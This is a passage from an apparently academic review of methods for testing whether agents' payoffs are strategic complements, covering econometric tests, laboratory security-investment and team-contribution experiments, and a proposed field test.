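If there is no correlation, the test can't determine the sign of δ. They add a second method for this case, which uses a factor that affects the other agents' payoffs but not the agent's own, such as a rival's local labor costs. If the agent acts more often where this factor makes its rivals act more often, δ is positive. This is the same idea as subsidizing only the supplier. Applying their methods to radio station data, they find that the incentive for stations to air commercials at the same time is stronger during rush hour and in smaller markets.

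The basic test would fail if the agents saw a threat that the researcher didn't. If half of all pairs face a high threat and invest with probability 0.8, and the rest face a low threat and invest with probability 0.2, both agents again invest in 34% of pairs, even if neither cares what the other does. When private information is correlated, de Paula and Tang suggest comparing one agent's choice in one game with another agent's choice in a separate game from the same group, such as the same market in a different period. This works if the groups play the same equilibrium throughout and the games within them are independent.

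Aradillas-López and Gandhi (2016), in *Estimation of games with ordered actions*, extend the covariance approach to choices of amount, such as how many stores a chain opens in a market. Their "strategic index" is the part of a player's payoff that captures whether rivals' actions are complements or substitutes and how much each rival matters. Under general restrictions on the shape of payoffs, equilibrium limits how this index can vary with the player's action, even if there are several equilibria. A researcher can reject any index that violates this limit. Correlated payoff shocks are a problem here too, and they discuss them in a supplement.

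### Tests that allow for correlated shocks

Kline (2016), in *The empirical content of games with bounded regressors*, studies agents who know each other's payoffs. Earlier methods often needed a variable that sometimes takes values so extreme that it settles an agent's choice whatever the others do. Kline replaces this with an assumption about the joint distribution of everything that the researcher can't observe, which is that its density has a single highest point. In Kline's payoff function, the cross-difference is

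Δ × (change in the others' total) × (change in own action),

so the sign of the single number Δ determines whether best responses rise or fall. Kline shows how to estimate this direction as a step toward estimating the rest of the payoff.

The assumption does not require the unobserved influences to be independent, so it can allow for some kinds of shared threat. But if half of all pairs face a severe threat and half face almost none, the density may have two equally high points, in which case the assumption fails. Because Δ has one sign, the payoff function also rules out investments being complements when total effort is low and substitutes when it is high.

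Echenique and Komunjer (2009), in *Testing Models With Multiple Equilibria by Quantile Methods*, test a prediction about equilibrium instead of estimating a payoff. When agents' incentives become stronger in a game with complementarities, the highest and lowest equilibria rise, but the average outcome can fall. Suppose a game has equilibria at 1, 5 and 9, and a subsidy moves them to 2, 4 and 10. If half of all groups are at the lowest equilibrium and half at the highest before the subsidy, the average is 5. If 80% are at the lowest and 20% at the highest afterwards, the average is 3.6.

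Echenique and Komunjer therefore look at the extremes of the distribution, which in this example rise from 1 to 2 and from 9 to 10. If very high or very low quantiles of spending fall as the outside factor increases, they reject the prediction. The method applies to continuous outcomes and does not require knowing the payoffs or how groups select an equilibrium. It also allows some correlation between the unobserved influences and the outside factor. Because it relies on the tails of the distribution, it needs a lot of data.

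### A test based on revealed preference

Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, ask whether the observed choices could be pure-strategy equilibria for some payoffs that satisfy single crossing. They assume no particular formula for payoffs, but they assume that agents are never indifferent between actions.

If a researcher could watch the same group under several conditions, they could simply check that an agent's action is never lower when the other agents' actions and the conditions that favor the agent's own action are all at least as high. Lazzati and colleagues call this requirement the revealed monotonicity axiom and prove that a group's choices fit single-crossing payoffs if and only if those choices satisfy it.

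Researchers usually see different groups under different conditions, so they need a second step. They list every pattern of behavior that satisfies the axiom and use linear programming to check whether some mixture of these patterns would produce the observed frequencies. The test requires the mix of payoffs in the population to be the same under all conditions.

In their main illustration, two firms decide whether to enter a market, and each firm's entry discourages the other's. Two factors, A and B, can make entry more attractive to the second firm:

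| Conditions for the second firm | Neither enters | Only first enters | Only second enters | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor present | 3/12 | 4/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 |
| Factor A | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Factor B | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

There are 64 possible patterns of behavior across the three conditions, and a mixture of seven that satisfy the axiom reproduces the table exactly. A common model cannot reproduce it, because that model assumes each factor adds the same amount to the second firm's profit in every market. Factor A causes the larger rise in the share of markets that both firms enter, so A would have to add more profit than B. But factor B causes the larger fall in the share that neither firm enters, so B would have to add more than A. The more general test allows factor A to matter more in some markets and factor B in others. A researcher who used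 only the common model might have wrongly concluded that the firms were not playing an equilibrium with single crossing.

Passing the test is weak evidence of complementarity, because agents who ignore each other also satisfy the axiom. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the largest share of groups in which given agents could be ignoring the others. Some interaction is needed to explain the data only if this share is below 100%.

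If the mix of payoffs can change freely with conditions, every data set passes the test. This kind of data also can't distinguish single crossing from increasing differences, because any group's choices that fit single crossing also fit payoffs with increasing differences. An experimenter could learn more by adding the same fixed cost at every level of earlier spending, since this can destroy single crossing but not increasing differences.

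### Adapting the tests to moves in turn

When agents move in turn and see earlier choices, the last agent is the easiest to test, because it responds to actions that have already happened and a researcher can apply the revealed monotonicity axiom to it directly. For an earlier agent, the same test can falsely reject complementarity. In the two-mover example, if the follower can spend at most 0.5, the subsidy to the follower lowers the leader's spending from 0.6 to 0.45 and leaves the follower's at 0.5. The subsidy doesn't directly make investment less attractive to the leader, and the follower spends as much as before, so the leader violates the axiom even though both payoffs have increasing differences. The extremes of the distribution of leaders' spending would also fall, so Echenique and Komunjer's test would reject complementarity too.

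Sequential investment also changes the covariance test. When the follower sees the leader's choice, their choices can be correlated even if their private information is independent and every pair plays the same equilibrium. With two agents, the follower's response is its probability of investing after the leader invests minus its probability of investing after the leader does not. The researcher can find the sign of this response without multiple equilibria, but can no longer use correlation to detect multiple equilibria. Comparing agents from separate games is also no longer useful, because an assembler has no reason to react to a supplier in another supply chain.

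The researcher also has to know who moved first. In *Identification of Sequential Games*, Yoon (2020) develops an estimator for games in which agents with private information take turns moving. The estimator works best with a variable that affects payoffs but not the order of moves. In simulations, Yoon found that assuming the wrong order can bias the estimates. In data on Walmart and Kmart, the two retailers appeared to enter one after the other, rather than simultaneously, in a significant portion of markets.

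### Laboratory tests of security spending

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and therefore knows whether they are complementary. The experiment tests whether people respond as the theory predicts.

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, had 95 students play a security game in groups of five or seven. In the basic version, each player started a round with 30 cents, risked losing 24 cents, and could pay 4 cents to reduce that risk. Everyone chose at the same time. Investing cut a player's risk from 40% to 38% if none of the other six invested, and from 28% to 8% if all of them did. The expected net value of investing was therefore −3.5 cents in the first case and 0.8 cents in the second, and investing was worthwhile only if at least five others invested. It was an equilibrium for everyone to invest, and also for no one to invest.

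The groups reached either equilibrium in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds. Players were no more likely to invest after a round in which investing would have been the best response to the others' choices. Instead, those who had not invested became about 9 percentage points more likely to do so after a loss. A researcher who saw only their behavior would have found no sign of the complementarity Shafran built into the payoffs. However, players had little reason to work out the best response because the incentive was tiny, and they could easily learn the wrong lesson because each loss depended partly on a random draw.

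When Shafran made investment free but adjusted the risks so that the expected payoffs stayed the same, groups reached an equilibrium in 10% of rounds. The rate fell to 4% when Shafran returned to the original game, which suggests that complexity was part of the reason groups rarely reached an equilibrium.

Shafran also tested two subsidies. Halving everyone's cost raised the share who invested by about 26 percentage points. The other subsidy paid the full cost for two of the seven players, whom Shafran modeled as always investing, to tip the rest of the group into investing. It raised investment among the other five by only about 6 points, an effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the estimate that allowed for lasting differences between groups. Each of the five still had to expect three of the other four to invest before investing too, so the subsidy made tipping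 easier but did not guarantee it.

In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) found that groups often failed to coordinate on high security when players chose simultaneously, and did better when players moved in a sequence they determined themselves. This fits the theory, in which visible investment can remove the worse equilibrium. But players who choose to go first may also be more willing to invest, so the comparison does not isolate how a later player responds to a given earlier choice. Groups in the experiment also coordinated more when players could prevent the largest single threat to themselves by investing.

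### When higher rewards reduce effort

An experiment that raises rewards and measures total effort can mislead when agents move in turn. Suppose a project is worth 0 to each of two agents if neither works, 40 if one does and 100 if both do. Working costs the leader 70 and the follower 50. The follower works only if the leader has worked, because its effort then adds 60, which exceeds its cost, instead of 40, which doesn't. The leader therefore works, and gets 100 − 70 = 30 instead of 0.

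If the follower's reward rises by half, its effort is worth at least 60 to it, so it works whatever the leader does. The leader can then get 40 by doing nothing but only 30 by working, so it stops working. The higher reward reduces the number of agents who work from two to one, even though the follower still gains more from working when the leader works.

Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014), in *Can higher rewards lead to less effort?*, use the term "incentive reversal" for a fall in effort after a rise in rewards. They show that it can happen when everyone is rational and cares only about money, and their two experiments provided supporting evidence. Such a fall is therefore not evidence against complementary payoffs.

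### Separating payoffs from reciprocity

People may also spend more after others do because they want to return a favor. An experimenter can separate this motive from complementarity in payoffs by comparing two games in which people see the same choices but only one has complementary payoffs.

Steiger and Zultan (2011), in *See No Evil*, did this with teams of four who moved in a fixed order within each of 12 rounds. The teams stayed together, but members could change positions between rounds. Each member decided whether to contribute at a cost of 650. The team's output depended on the number of contributors:

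| Contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with increasing returns | 180 | 190 | 220 | 310 | 500 |
| Output with constant returns | 180 | 260 | 340 | 420 | 500 |

The first two movers received 4 for each unit of output and the last two received 5. With constant returns, each contribution added 80 units, worth 320 or 400 to the contributor, which was less than the contribution cost. With increasing returns, the last mover's contribution added 190 units, worth 950 to that player, if all three earlier movers had contributed. If only two had, it added 90 units, worth 450, so the last mover gained by contributing only when everyone before had done so.

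In each game, some teams saw no earlier choices, some saw only the previous member's choice, and some saw all earlier choices. There were 64 participants in each of the six treatments. Steiger and Zultan estimated how much more likely later movers were to contribute if everyone they could see had done so. For a typical team in the last round, their estimates imply these probabilities of contributing:

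| What members saw | Returns | After seeing a failure to contribute | After seeing only contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous choice | Constant | 31% | 63% |
| Previous choice | Increasing | 17% | 98% |
| All earlier choices | Constant | 15% | 53% |
| All earlier choices | Increasing | 12% | 98% |

With constant returns, seeing only contributions raises the probability of contributing by 32 to 38 percentage points, even though the payoffs contain no complementarity. With increasing returns, the rise is 81 to 86 points. The difference suggests that complementary payoffs account for almost 50 points, and that attributing the whole response to them would overstate their effect by more than half.

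The subtraction isn't exact. A contribution may seem more generous when it makes others' contributions more valuable, which would strengthen reciprocity in the increasing-returns game. The teams also stayed together, so the choices members saw partly reflected their own choices in earlier rounds. And when members who saw only the previous choice saw a contribution, they became more likely to believe that unseen members had contributed too, so they were responding to more than one person's action. An experimenter could avoid these problems by telling participants that a computer had picked the earlier contributions at random. Participants would then have no favor to return and nothing to infer about anyone else, so any remaining response should come from the payoffs.

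Seeing earlier choices also affected how much teams contributed overall. In the last six rounds with increasing returns, members contributed 44% of the time if they saw no earlier choices, 79% if they saw the previous one and 76% if they saw all of them. This matches the prediction that visible choices rule out the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. However, the effect took time to appear, and in the first round members who could see all earlier choices contributed less than those who saw none.

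With constant returns, the corresponding shares were 47%, 55% and 42%, and the differences were not statistically significant. These overall shares combine opposite effects along the chain. Early movers contributed more when others could see them, but the last two movers contributed less when they could see everyone, because they were more likely to see someone who had not contributed.

Other experiments confirm that what people can see of others' choices affects their behavior even without complementary incentives. Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, used a security game in which not investing is a player's best choice in any single round, whatever the other player does. Players' decisions still depended strongly on how much they could learn about the other's choices. Ghidoni and Suetens, in *The Effect of Sequentiality on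 Cooperation in Repeated Games*, found that moving in turn raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentive to cooperate was moderate, even though cooperation could be an equilibrium under the same conditions whether players moved in turn or simultaneously. They attribute the increase to lower uncertainty about what the other player would do.

### Designing a field test

The field tests described above use data from radio commercials and store openings, where agents are not guarding against a shared loss. Lending is a closer model, because a loan is riskier if a borrower's other lenders withdraw. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011), in *Public Information and Coordination*, studied a reform in Argentina that forced lenders to share previously private negative assessments of borrowers. A lender that had made such an assessment learned nothing new about the borrower,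 but it knew that other lenders were about to see the bad news. These lenders cut their credit in anticipation, which separates a reaction to other lenders from a reaction to the news.

A test of security spending must similarly separate the effect of a supplier's spending from the effect of news about the threat. A government could award suppliers grants for security upgrades by public lottery, then compare the later security budgets of the winners' and losers' customers. Because everyone would know that the winners were chosen at random, an upgrade would not signal danger. The researcher would have to measure customers' spending and not just their breaches, because a safer supplier could reduce breaches even if its customers cut their own precautions.
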